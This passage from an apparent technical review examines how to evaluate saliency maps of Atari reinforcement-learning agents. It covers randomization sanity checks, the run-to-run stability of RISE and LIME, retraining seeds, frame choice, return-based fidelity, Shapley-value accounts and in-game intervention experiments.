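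Binder and colleagues suggest measuring the change only at input features to which the network responds. They consider these features hard to define in general, but for perturbation maps of Atari frames we can easily approximate them by leaving out every position where the perturbation doesn't alter the frame. This would stop the background from inflating the similarity, though it wouldn't remove the effect of large activations.

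They also argue that randomizing a layer may have little effect in networks with skip connections, which carry some activations past the layer unchanged. When they randomized one convolutional layer in a ResNet-34 classifier, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP maps barely changed. A standard DQN has no skip connections, but this would matter for agents that do.

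### When a random network gives a similar map

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can also make a method fail the test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network should respond to it, but a random network may too. The two networks' maps can then look alike even if the method depends on the weights.

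They describe this as confounding, since the task determines both the training of the network and the images on which we compare the maps. To account for it, they average the effect of training over several possible tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] · P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image x. The original test corresponds to using only natural tasks, such as recognizing the digit.

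Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere different from a random one:

- In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to tell whether an image was complete.
- In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
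- In the third, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, as their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. In the tasks with two objects, both methods highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients, and that sensitivity to the weights may be too weak a condition to distinguish between existing methods.

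This evidence shows that Guided Backpropagation is more than an edge detector, but it doesn't answer every criticism of the method. It comes from judging example maps by eye and comparing the trained network with whole networks that hadn't learned the task. If the lower layers learned to suppress the baboon, a map could omit it without depending on the output layer at all. The designed tasks therefore don't test for the insensitivity to the output layer that the first step of a cascading randomization reveals.

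Breakout resembles the digit task because a random network has little to respond to except the ball, the paddle and the bricks. An Atari version of the redesigned test could add a decoy, such as a second ball that passes through everything and never affects the score. A trained agent might learn to ignore the decoy while a random network still responded to it. We would first have to move or remove the decoy to check that the trained agent ignored it.

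### Repairing the test

One proposed change to the test is to randomize the layers from the bottom up instead of from the top down. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In both orders, the classifiers' accuracy fell to chance after one layer was randomized, but the maps changed faster from the bottom up. Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺-rule version of LRP had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, but appeared much more sensitive to bottom-up randomization.

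This repair has a serious drawback for agents. Once the bottom layer is random, every later layer receives meaningless input, so the test can no longer show whether a map depends on the output layer. Noise Sensitivity would probably look much better in this order because its scores depend on the learned lower layers, and the test would miss the weakness that Huber and colleagues found.

Hedström and colleagues also propose two new versions of the test. The smooth version averages a method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to reduce the effect of random variation. As expected, gradient methods did worse in this version. But the gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

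If each map takes three seconds, computing 50 maps for each of 1,000 Atari frames, for the trained agent and five stages of randomization, would take more than ten days per method and game. The added noise would also put specks on the black background, which is probably why SmoothGrad failed in Helmboldt's Breakout test.

The efficient version needs only two maps, one from the trained network and one from a fully random network. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

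ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative increase in entropy, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained. Hedström and colleagues reason that a map of a random network should be more complex because it has nothing meaningful to show.

The noise map seeded by the weights no longer passes this version, because its entropy is about the same before and after randomization. But this version ignores where the scores are. In the earlier LIME example, randomization gave the four superpixels the same scores in a different order. The histogram is the same, so the result is 0, even though the rank correlation between the maps is 0. An edge detector's map doesn't change at all and also gets 0, so the efficient version can't distinguish a map that ignores the weights from one whose scores have been rearranged.

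It is also unclear why a random DQN should produce a more complex map. The argument relies on a random classifier being less certain about its label, but a DQN outputs Q-values, which are not probabilities. If a method gives the black background a constant score, most pixels stay in the same bin whatever the weights are, which limits how much the entropy can rise.

On classifiers, the efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the original test's result. Random maps scored lower than they did on the original test, but in some settings they still ranked above GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of each version from 0 to 1, based partly on whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances. Over the 16 combinations of classifier, dataset and methods they report, the average rating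 was only slightly higher for the efficient version (0.65) and the smooth version (0.62) than for the original (0.61).

Researchers still disagree about how to compare the maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because Binder and colleagues criticized it, but keeps edge histograms and the rank correlation of absolute scores. Leaving out SSIM doesn't avoid the problem, because the proof about noise also covers rank correlation, and the structure that survives randomization is most visible in absolute scores.

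*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice of similarity measure can matter. After full randomization of an image classifier, its own maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, but the rank correlation was negative and the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. The measures also disagreed for RISE, but less strongly. Cosine similarity is misleadingly high here because all the scores are positive. Two unrelated maps that both have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

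### Noise Sensitivity and LIME reconsidered

The finding that Noise Sensitivity depends little on the output layer still holds despite these criticisms, but it should be interpreted more narrowly. If the method gives similar maps for the trained and randomized agents, the same patches disturb the Q-values of both. Each map can accurately show what disturbs its own agent's outputs, so the similarity isn't necessarily a measurement error.

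The argument about large activations fits the earlier calculation for a random output layer. Binder and colleagues also find that the test is most misleading for unsigned scores, such as the squared changes in Noise Sensitivity.

Noise Sensitivity is still a poor way to explain a choice between actions, and we can see this without the randomization test. Its formula doesn't include the chosen action, so it gives the same map for "left" as for "right".

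The comparison with the repaired version is also stronger evidence than a ranking of unrelated methods, because only the score differed between the two versions. A black background or a difference in the perturbation therefore can't explain the result. But the fact that the repaired version passed is only weak evidence of its quality, since random output weights can scramble the signs of its scores whether or not the original map was useful.

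LIME's high similarity on edge histograms is even weaker evidence of a fault, since it probably comes from the fixed superpixel borders. Comparing one score per superpixel, rather than edges between pixels, would avoid this problem. LIME's pass on the other two measures is probably also valid, but rerunning LIME on the trained agent would show how much of the change in its maps came from random sampling.

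Another problem is that LIME can give every pixel the same score when the network is fully random. This happened in *Playing the network backward* with a randomized ResNet-50, whose output no longer depended on the superpixels. The paper set the similarity of such maps to 0 by convention, which counts as a perfect pass. LIME's maps for the Atari agents probably weren't constant, because a constant map has no edges and their edge histograms remained highly correlated.

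### What defenders can still claim

Both Binder and colleagues and Yona and Greenfeld criticize the test but accept its basic premise that an explanation should depend on the model it explains. They object to treating every high similarity as a failure, or every low one as a sign of quality. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

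Used this way, the test excludes few methods. Hedström and colleagues examined ten, and all of them passed because their maps changed to some degree. But the test can still identify a method whose maps barely change. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Those layers turn the detected features into class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't explain why the network scored one class above another. It may still show which features the lower layers detect.

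Defenders can also point out that the test helps find bugs. If a program accidentally draws every map from the original agent, or from the frame alone, randomizing the weights will reveal the mistake. Insertion curves might not reveal it on Atari, where marking the visible objects may be enough for a good score.

Researchers don't agree on whether to call this property faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, classifies the randomization test as a measure of fidelity. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather models, calls what the test measures "sensitivity" and reserves "faithfulness" for deletion tests. Calling the property sensitivity makes it harder to mistake a pass for evidence that the map marks the right pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting at least one randomization check and separate measures of faithfulness and stability.

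## Are the maps stable from one run to the next?

Of the five methods in the Atari benchmark, only RISE and LIME draw random masks, so their maps differ between runs even when nothing else changes. With the benchmark's 1,000 masks, the noise in a RISE map can exceed the effect of a real object. Maps can also change when the frame differs slightly, someone retrains the agent, or the researchers pick other frames.

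No published study appears to have rerun RISE or LIME on the same Atari frame and agent and compared the maps. We therefore have to judge the stability of these random-mask methods from a calculation and from results on other kinds of models.

### Random masks

RISE adds up the outputs of the masked frames in which a pixel is visible and divides the total by pN, the expected number of such frames. Suppose that hiding parts of the screen has no effect, so every masked frame gets the same output μ. The map should then be flat. But the number of masks that happen to leave a pixel visible, K, varies from pixel to pixel, and the score varies with it:

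S(λ) = μK / (pN)

If each mask leaves the pixel visible with probability p, K has a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). The standard deviation of the score is therefore

μ √((1 − p) / (pN))

Huber and colleagues used p = 0.5 and N = 1,000, and their Pac-Man agent's Q-values ranged from around 1 to around 50. The noise is 1.58 if the masked frames have a Q-value of 50, and 0.03 if they have a Q-value of 1.

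Now suppose a piece of fruit adds d to the Q-value whenever it is visible. Its expected score is higher than that of empty background by (1 − p)d, so the ratio of signal to noise is about

(d / μ) √(p(1 − p)N)

With μ = 50, fruit that adds 2 points stands out by 1, less than the noise of 1.58. Fruit that adds 10 points stands out by 5, about three times the noise. The ratio of this difference to the noise is highest at p = 0.5 and grows only with the square root of the number of masks.

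This calculation treats each pixel of a mask as an independent on-off switch. Real RISE masks are smoother. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes how they are made by bilinear interpolation of a coarse grid, which gives many pixels values between 0 and 1. Along one axis, a pixel at a fraction u of the way between two cells has (1 − u)² + u² times the variance of a single cell, a factor that averages 2/3. Over both axes the average is 4/9, so the noise falls by a third, from 1.58 to about 1.05. But neighboring pixels now share their noise, and with an 8 × 8 grid it forms smooth blobs about ten pixels wide, which a viewer could easily mistake for objects.

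A simple correction removes most of the noise. Apart from the effect of interpolation, a pixel's expected score is the mean output when it is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes, and most of that is the mean output over all masks, which is the same for every pixel and says nothing about their ranking. We can subtract it before weighting the outputs:

S′(λ) = (1 / pN) · Σ (q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) − q̄) · Mᵢ(λ)

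Here q̄ is the average output over the N masked frames. If all the outputs are equal, every score is now exactly 0. If they vary with standard deviation σ, the formula for the noise at a pixel with no effect is the same as before, with σ in place of μ. For σ = 5, the noise falls from about 1.6 to 0.16. Getting the same improvement by using more masks would take about 100,000 masks, or over two and a half minutes per map on the benchmark's hardware. Subtracting a constant from the finished map wouldn't help, because the noise is already in it.

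Measurements on other models suggest that 1,000 masks are often too few. *GeoXplain* (2026), a study of weather models, compared RISE maps made from independent sets of masks. Their average correlation rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. The study covers only nine cases, but the increase is what averaging out random noise should produce. If two maps have a correlation of r, using k times as many masks should raise it to

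kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Starting from 0.06, 32 times as many masks gives 0.67. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.9 would take about 4,300 masks.

In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) found slower convergence on an image classifier. They ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 photographs, with 32,768 masks per run, and the three maps converged for only 389 photographs. This count depends on how close the maps had to be, a threshold they chose from the distribution of distances they observed. For a photograph of a goldfish, the maps converged at p = 0.1 but not at p = 0.5. The signal-to-noise formula favors p = 0.5, but it doesn't account for how differently a network may respond when most of the image is hidden.

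RISE's maps of Atari agents beat random maps in 14 of the benchmark's 16 insertion comparisons, so they aren't pure noise. But those scores are averages over 1,000 frames, and a user who looks at one map doesn't benefit from that averaging.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) explains that LIME's weights can also differ between runs, because each run fits its linear model to newly drawn samples. *S-LIME* (2021) used LIME 100 times to explain one prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data. LIME consistently selected only three features, and even their order changed. If its linear model has a constant term, though, LIME avoids the noise that a large average output adds to RISE's maps, because the constant can fit identical outputs exactly with every weight at 0.

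*BayLIME* (2020) points out that the practical way to speed up LIME is to query the model less often, which makes the explanations less consistent. Because of the time limit in the Atari benchmark, Huber and colleagues kept settings that used 1,000 samples for Felzenszwalb, 1,500 for Quickshift and 2,000 for SLIC, although the highest-scoring setting for each of these segmentation algorithms used 3,000. With about 200 SLIC segments, 2,000 samples is about ten per fitted weight.

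### Small changes to the frame

Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a map that changes completely from one to the next is hard to use. Zuo and colleagues measured this kind of stability for VisionMask and five other methods with the local Lipschitz estimate (LLE):

LLE(s) = max ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖ / ‖s − s′‖, over frames s′ within a distance ε of s

Here f(s) is the map of frame s. The estimate is the largest change in the map relative to the change in the frame, so lower is better. They also report sparseness, the Gini index of the scores' absolute values. It is 0% if every pixel has the same score and close to 100% if a single pixel has all of it. These are the results for the three Atari games, in percent:

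| | LLE: Enduro | LLE: Seaquest | LLE: Ms. Pac-Man | Sparseness: Enduro | Sparseness: Seaquest | Sparseness: Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 82.9 | 75.1 | 57.4 |
| SARFA | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 66.5 |
| Explainer | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 81.2 | 97.5 | 81.2 |
| VisionMask | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 80.0 | 97.6 | 89.5 |
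| LIME | 47.9 | 17.3 | 9.1 | 90.2 | 97.7 | 96.6 |

RISE looks by far the most stable, partly because its maps are almost uniform, and a completely uniform map would have an LLE of 0. Another reason, according to Zuo and colleagues, is that they created the neighboring frames with the same type of perturbation that RISE uses. They conclude that RISE's maps contain little information.

RISE had the third-best insertion score of the six methods in Ms. Pac-Man, so its ranking of the pixels was useful even though the scores it gave them were close together. They were probably close because every RISE score includes the mean output. Suppose a map's scores run from 0.80 to 0.84. Stretching them to run from 0 to 1 keeps the ranking but multiplies the LLE by 25, so an LLE of 0.01 would become 0.25, about the same as SARFA's in Enduro. Comparing the LLE of two methods makes sense only if their maps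 are on the same scale.

LIME's poor result probably has two causes. A slight change in the frame can move the borders between superpixels, which changes the score of every pixel that ends up in a different superpixel. New random samples can also change the weights. The LLE measures both effects together if the program draws new samples for each neighboring frame, but it misses the sampling noise if the program reuses the same samples, as it could with RISE's masks too.

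The estimates themselves seem to vary a lot. For VisionMask on Super Mario Bros., the main comparison gives an LLE of 38.0 and a sparseness of 82.3, but the tables comparing design choices give 62.6 and 62.3 for the default version. The insertion and deletion scores are nearly the same in both places. The gap between LIME and RISE is too large for this variation to explain, but the small differences between Noise Sensitivity and SARFA may not be meaningful.

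Xiong and colleagues used a related measure, relative input stability (RIS), in *XRL-Bench*. It compares percentage changes:

RIS = max ‖(e − e′) / e‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

Here x and x′ are the original and altered frames, e and e′ are their maps, and ε_min prevents division by zero. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the RIS unchanged, but adding a constant still lowers it, so RISE would still benefit from the offset in its scores. The measure is also awkward for Atari frames, because most pixels are black and a percentage change from 0 is undefined. A program has to replace those zeros, and the result may depend on the value it uses.

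The benchmark compares SARFA and Noise Sensitivity with three methods that use the network's internal values: Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. DeepSHAP compares each neuron's activation with its activation on reference inputs, and GradientSHAP is a randomized variant of Integrated Gradients. The table also shows how often the agent kept its action after the researchers blacked out the highest-scored pixels, averaged over different numbers of pixels. Lower is better in every column.

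| | RIS: Breakout | RIS: Pong | Action kept: Breakout | Action kept: Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.375 | 0.044 | 0.162 | 0.111 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.109 | 0.758 | 0.292 | 0.128 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.659 | 5.490 | 0.260 | 0.114 |
| SARFA | 0.653 | 2.291 | 0.253 | 0.147 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.649 | 3.570 | 0.258 | 0.148 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients are the most stable, but which of the two is more stable depends on the game, and the benchmark has one agent per game and no error bars. Stability also doesn't predict the masking result. Integrated Gradients is the most stable method in Breakout but the worst at finding pixels that change the action. GradientSHAP is the least stable in Pong but second best at finding those pixels.

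The masking comparison slightly favors the methods with negative scores. Xiong and colleagues ranked pixels by raw score and by absolute score, then kept the better result. The two rankings are identical for SARFA and Noise Sensitivity, whose scores they treat as always positive, so these methods can't benefit from the choice. They didn't test RISE or LIME on these games.

Both stability measures also penalize some changes that a faithful map should show. If Pac-Man is at a junction and a ghost moves by one pixel, the agent may switch from left to right, and the reasons for its move may change too. Reporting how much the agent's Q-values changed between the two frames would help us tell whether the instability comes from the map or the agent.

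### Retraining the agent

An agent's final weights depend on a random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and the chance events in its training. The best evidence on how the seed affects maps of Atari agents comes from *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It compares agents on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, with ten seeds each for A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of future rewards instead of just the average.

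Beylier and colleagues reduced each agent's maps to a profile that gives the share of relevance on each type of object. They then ranked the distances between all pairs of the 40 profiles for a game and computed

R = (r_between − r_within) / (M / 2)

Here r_between is the average rank of pairs trained with different algorithms, r_within is the average rank of pairs trained with the same one, and M is the number of pairs, 780. R is 1 if every same-algorithm pair is closer than every different-algorithm pair, and around 0 if the algorithm makes no difference. R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings. Profiles from three other saliency methods also differed substantially between algorithms in Breakout and Space Invaders, with five agents per algorithm.

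Retraining with a new seed therefore changes an agent's profile less than switching to another algorithm does. Because R uses only ranks, it doesn't show how similar two agents trained with the same algorithm are. A profile is also much coarser than a map. In Breakout it consists of four numbers, averaged over 50 frames. Two agents could have identical profiles, with 60% of the relevance on the bricks, even if that relevance falls on the left side of the wall for one agent and on the right for the other. No published study appears to have compared pixel-level maps across retrained Atari agents.

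When the maps of two retrained agents differ, the method may be unreliable or the agents may have learned different things. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the play itself can vary. The researchers trained three algorithms on five Atari games, with ten seeds each, and let each trained agent play 100 games. In Space Invaders, one algorithm's pooled scores from all ten agents formed two clusters, so the seed mattered. In Q\*bert, the scores of single agents formed two clusters, and few games ended near the average of 2,425, which fell between them.

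The Breakout scores covered almost the whole range possible in the first level. Their mean was 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, which implies a standard deviation of about 100 points if the standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games. A spread this wide may also help explain why Helmboldt's deletion curves for Breakout were so uneven, since they used one game per setting. Clary and colleagues left out DQN because it took too long to train, and they didn't compute any saliency maps.

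Comparing a handful of retrained agents is risky for the same reason. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that when researchers compare average scores from five runs per game, a change that does nothing looks like an improvement more than half the time. The finding is about Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives agents little training data. Comparing saliency maps from five agents could easily go wrong in the same way.

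Even agents that behave identically can have different maps. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks with different seeds to imitate the same optimal policy. They then used formal verification to find networks that visited the same states with the same probabilities and took the same actions. Gradient-based rankings of the input features still differed between some of these networks. The inputs were short lists of numbers, not Atari screens.

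The maps may differ because the networks themselves differ, rather than because the gradients are faulty. Two networks can agree on every state they reach in play and still respond differently to an altered one. A saliency map measures responses to altered inputs, so it can pick up these differences. Gross and colleagues also found that combining such networks could make them more robust when the environment changed, which suggests that the internal differences were real.

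We can test which explanation is right by checking whether the agents respond differently to the objects on which their maps disagree. Beylier and colleagues did this in a custom version of Pong with two balls. Some agents earned rewards only from the first ball, and others also earned them for hitting the second. The two groups' profiles were almost completely separate (R = 0.97 for 100 agents). When an agent could reach only one of the balls, it usually went for the one that had more relevance in its maps. The maps in this experiment differed because the policies did, but we have no comparable evidence for Atari agents that differ only in their seed.

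### Choosing the frames

The ± figures that Huber and colleagues report with their insertion scores are standard deviations over 1,000 frames from a single agent, not margins of error. For the advantage with black fill in Pac-Man, SARFA scores 1.70 ± 0.8 and Occlusion Sensitivity 1.23 ± 1.6. These ranges overlap, but the overlap is weak evidence about whether the averages differ. If the frames were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06, and the gap of 0.47 would be about eight times that.

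The gap is less certain because frames from one stream of play are similar. Suppose the scores of neighboring frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. The 1,000 frames are then equivalent to about 53 independent ones, the standard error rises to about 0.25, and the gap is less than twice the standard error. We can't tell from either calculation what would happen with another agent. For RISE and LIME, the ± includes some noise from the random masks as well as real differences between frames.

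The ten Pac-Man frames used for tuning show more directly how much the choice of frames matters. For the advantage, the ranking of Occlusion Sensitivity versions on these frames had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking. Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs are in the same order, was lower at 0.85, so about 350 of the 378 pairs of versions were in the same order and 28 were reversed. For the Q-value, Kendall's correlation was 0.81.

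These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Huber and colleagues picked the best of 22 sets by comparing each with the full 1,000 frames and then reported the correlation on those same frames. A new set of ten might do worse. The selection algorithm also worked well only when it had to choose very different frames. With a looser requirement, its sets did worse than random ones. Ten frames may therefore be enough to compare settings of one method, but probably only if the frames are varied.

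Object profiles seem to depend less on the frames used. Beylier and colleagues varied the number of frames from 5 to 200 and found that the profiles' values changed but their overall pattern stayed the same, even with few frames. In Breakout, they also compared one fixed set of frames with new sets collected at each point in training. For the DQN agents, the two approaches gave different relevance for the ball and the bricks at some points during training, but the final profiles agreed. They used only frames in which every object was present and none overlapped, so these results may not hold when objects overlap.

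A single experiment could separate all of these effects. Running a method five times with new masks on each of 100 varied frames, for each of ten retrained agents, would produce 5,000 maps. At three seconds per map, this would take a little over four hours. Differences between agents or frames would be meaningful only if they exceeded the differences between reruns.

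## Do scores on single frames tell us what the policy relies on over time?

Scores on single frames don't show by themselves what the policy relies on over time. An insertion or deletion curve measures how one output changes as we add pixels to one frame or remove them from it. But a policy covers every state, and the reward for a move may arrive hundreds of frames later. A map can therefore rank the pixels of every frame correctly and still mislead us about how the agent plays.

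### A ball and its shadow

Suppose a ball falls on the left or the right half of the screen, equally often, and its shadow is always on the same side. The agent moves its paddle left or right and earns 1 point for each catch. Only these two objects affect its Q-values:

| What the frame shows | Advantage of moving right | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and shadow on the right | 0.5 | right |
| Ball on the right, no shadow | 0.3 | right |
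| Shadow on the right, no ball | 0.2 | right |
| Neither | 0 | left or right at random |
| Ball on the right, shadow on the left | −0.1 | left |

The network treats the left side as a mirror image of the right. The last row never occurs in play.

A map that ranks the ball first gets the best possible score on both tests. If each step restores or removes one object, its insertion area is 0.275 and its deletion area is 0.225, compared with 0.225 and 0.275 for a map that ranks the shadow first. The same happens in every frame, so testing 1,000 frames makes no difference.

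The agent doesn't need the ball. If we hid it in every frame, the agent would still use the shadow to move the paddle to the correct side, and it would catch every ball. Someone who looked at these maps, though, would probably conclude that the agent follows the ball and uses the shadow as a minor cue. In the deletion curve, the advantage is still positive after the ball disappears, which hints that the shadow is enough, but the area under the curve doesn't show this.

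The agent would also follow the shadow if the two ever separated. Neither curve can reveal this, because hiding pixels never moves an object.

### Measuring the loss of return

One remedy is to measure the points an agent loses during play. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a fidelity score as the difference in performance before and after perturbing a fixed number of critical pixels, states or data points. For pixels, we can write it as

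fidelity = η(π) − η(π′)

where η is the expected total reward, π is the agent with intact frames, and π′ is the same agent when we perturb the highest-scored pixels at every step. A larger loss means a more faithful map. The survey also describes the reverse test, in which removing the noncritical pixels should make little difference. Helmboldt's deletion of pixels during Breakout games is a test of the first kind.

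Measuring return gives more weight to the frames that most affect the outcome. Averaging single-frame scores over 1,000 frames counts a quiet moment as much as one in which the agent is about to lose a life. Cheng and colleagues report that interfering with just 10% of an agent's time steps, chosen by an explanation method, can substantially reduce its reward. One such method, StateMask, trains a second network to find the steps at which a random move would hardly affect the final reward. StateMask shows when the agent's decisions matter, but not which pixels they depend on. We could combine the two approaches by testing saliency maps only on the steps that StateMask identifies as critical.

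However, lost return is a poor measure of what the agent relies on when one object can substitute for another. In the example, removing the ball doesn't lower the return, so a map that marks only the ball has a fidelity of 0, the same as a map that marks empty background. Removing the shadow as well lowers the return from 1 point per ball to 0.5, so the result depends on how many pixels we remove. The reverse test doesn't help either, because the agent plays perfectly whether we keep only the ball or only the shadow.

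A large loss can also come from rare mistakes. If the missing pixels cause a fatal move in 1% of steps, the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. The pixels the map marked in the other 99% of steps may have been unimportant.

### Action, predicted value and return

An agent's moves can also change without affecting its return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes an agent at a junction where the left and right routes to the destination are equally short. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, so the sign determines the turn but doesn't affect performance.

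Their framework, SVERL, measures these influences separately. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the result of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the features of a state, such as a coordinate or a square on a board. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out i, and v(C) is the result when the agent knows only the features in C. In other words, we reveal the features one at a time in every possible order, and φᵢ is the average change when we reveal feature i. The values add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.

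The meaning of a Shapley value depends on what v measures. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes behavior, predictions and outcomes. For behavior, v is the probability of an action, and for predictions, it is the estimate of future return. For outcomes, v is the return the agent would receive if it saw only the features in C whenever it was in this state, but saw all features in every other state.

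They illustrate the difference with a car that passes two road signs, each with a direction and a distance. The first points right and gives 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Every move costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction, both turns lead there equally fast. At the second, a wrong turn ends the trip. Direction and distance have equal Shapley values in this example, so the table shows the value for either one:

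| | Probability of the turn taken | Predicted return | Return earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Second sign | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The first sign determines the turn. It lowers the predicted return, because it shows that the car is still far away, but it doesn't affect the return earned. Without the second sign, the car would turn the wrong way half the time, and its expected return would fall from 9 to 4.

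In the Atari benchmark, the advantage test is closest to the first column and the Q-value test to the second. Neither test measures the third. Beechey and colleagues show how much this omission can matter, using a tic-tac-toe agent that always draws against a perfect opponent. The predicted return is 0 in every state, so no square gets any credit for the prediction, even when the agent must block a winning line or lose. In that position, the opponent's two marks on the line get the most credit for the return the agent earns.

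We can't summarize a policy just by averaging the values for single states. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contributions to the probability of an action always average to 0 over the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits each one. In the road-sign example, each feature contributes 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. The values for predicted return also average to 0, but those for the return earned generally don't.

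The 2023 version of the framework also measures a feature's global contribution by hiding the feature in every state at once. In one small grid world, the agent's x coordinate contributed 1.43 points of return and its y coordinate 0.64. Yet in one square, the y coordinate's local contribution was negative, because revealing y without x made the wrong move more likely.

### What it means not to know a feature

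SVERL handles hidden features by averaging over the states the agent visits in which the known features have the same values, instead of filling them in with black or noise. This avoids impossible frames, but it can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. In the ball example, the position of either the ball or the shadow reveals the correct side, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25 for the move, even if the network never uses the shadow.

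The alternative is to take the unknown features from another randomly chosen state, whether or not they fit the known ones. A feature that the network ignores then always gets a value of 0. But this creates frames in which the ball and the shadow are on opposite sides. The agent follows the shadow in those frames, so the shadow's value becomes 0.5 and the ball's becomes 0.

For the same agent, the single-frame tests therefore favor the ball, one Shapley account divides the credit equally, and the other gives all the credit to the shadow. The first account shows which information is enough to predict the move in normal play. Beechey and colleagues mainly use this account because they consider an agent's response to an impossible state uninterpretable. The second account is closer to measuring faithfulness because it depends on what the network responds to.

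Either account would be difficult to apply to Atari pixels, because an exact calculation needs every subset of features, which is infeasible for thousands of pixels. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains networks to estimate the values instead. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but there were no exact values to check those estimates against. The paper does not test the method on images.

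Pixels also cause a problem for the averaging, because a few hundred known pixels may match no recorded frame except the original. The average then includes only that frame, so revealing more pixels doesn't change it.

Using whole objects as features would avoid much of this, since five objects have only 32 subsets. Beechey and colleagues suggest grouping features for vision tasks. This would give one score per object rather than a pixel map, and we could compare each score with the total that a saliency map gives that object.

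Even exact Shapley values can hide how objects work together. In the earlier Breakout example, the ball is the most useful single object, but the paddle and bricks are the most useful pair. The Shapley values are about 0.37 for the ball and 0.32 each for the paddle and the bricks. These values don't show that the paddle and the bricks are each nearly useless alone.

### Changing objects inside the game

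The most direct way to find out what an agent does when the ball and its shadow separate is to separate them in the game. Atrey and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. They turned impressions from saliency maps, including the one about Breakout tunnels, into claims that an experiment could refute. In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, the maps strongly highlighted the score display, so Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, reset it at intervals, randomized it or made it count down. The agent's reward changed in every case, often because it died early, but the pattern of highlighting on the display stayed almost the same. They also tested the claim that the maps highlight enemies close to the player, and found that moving enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on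 their saliency. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them. Huber and colleagues, who also object that the reader rather than the map may be wrong, note that this way of testing takes a lot of human effort.

The Amidar experiments support the objection. People who made the claim about enemies probably misread the maps, because distance and saliency were at most weakly correlated even in 1,000 unaltered frames.

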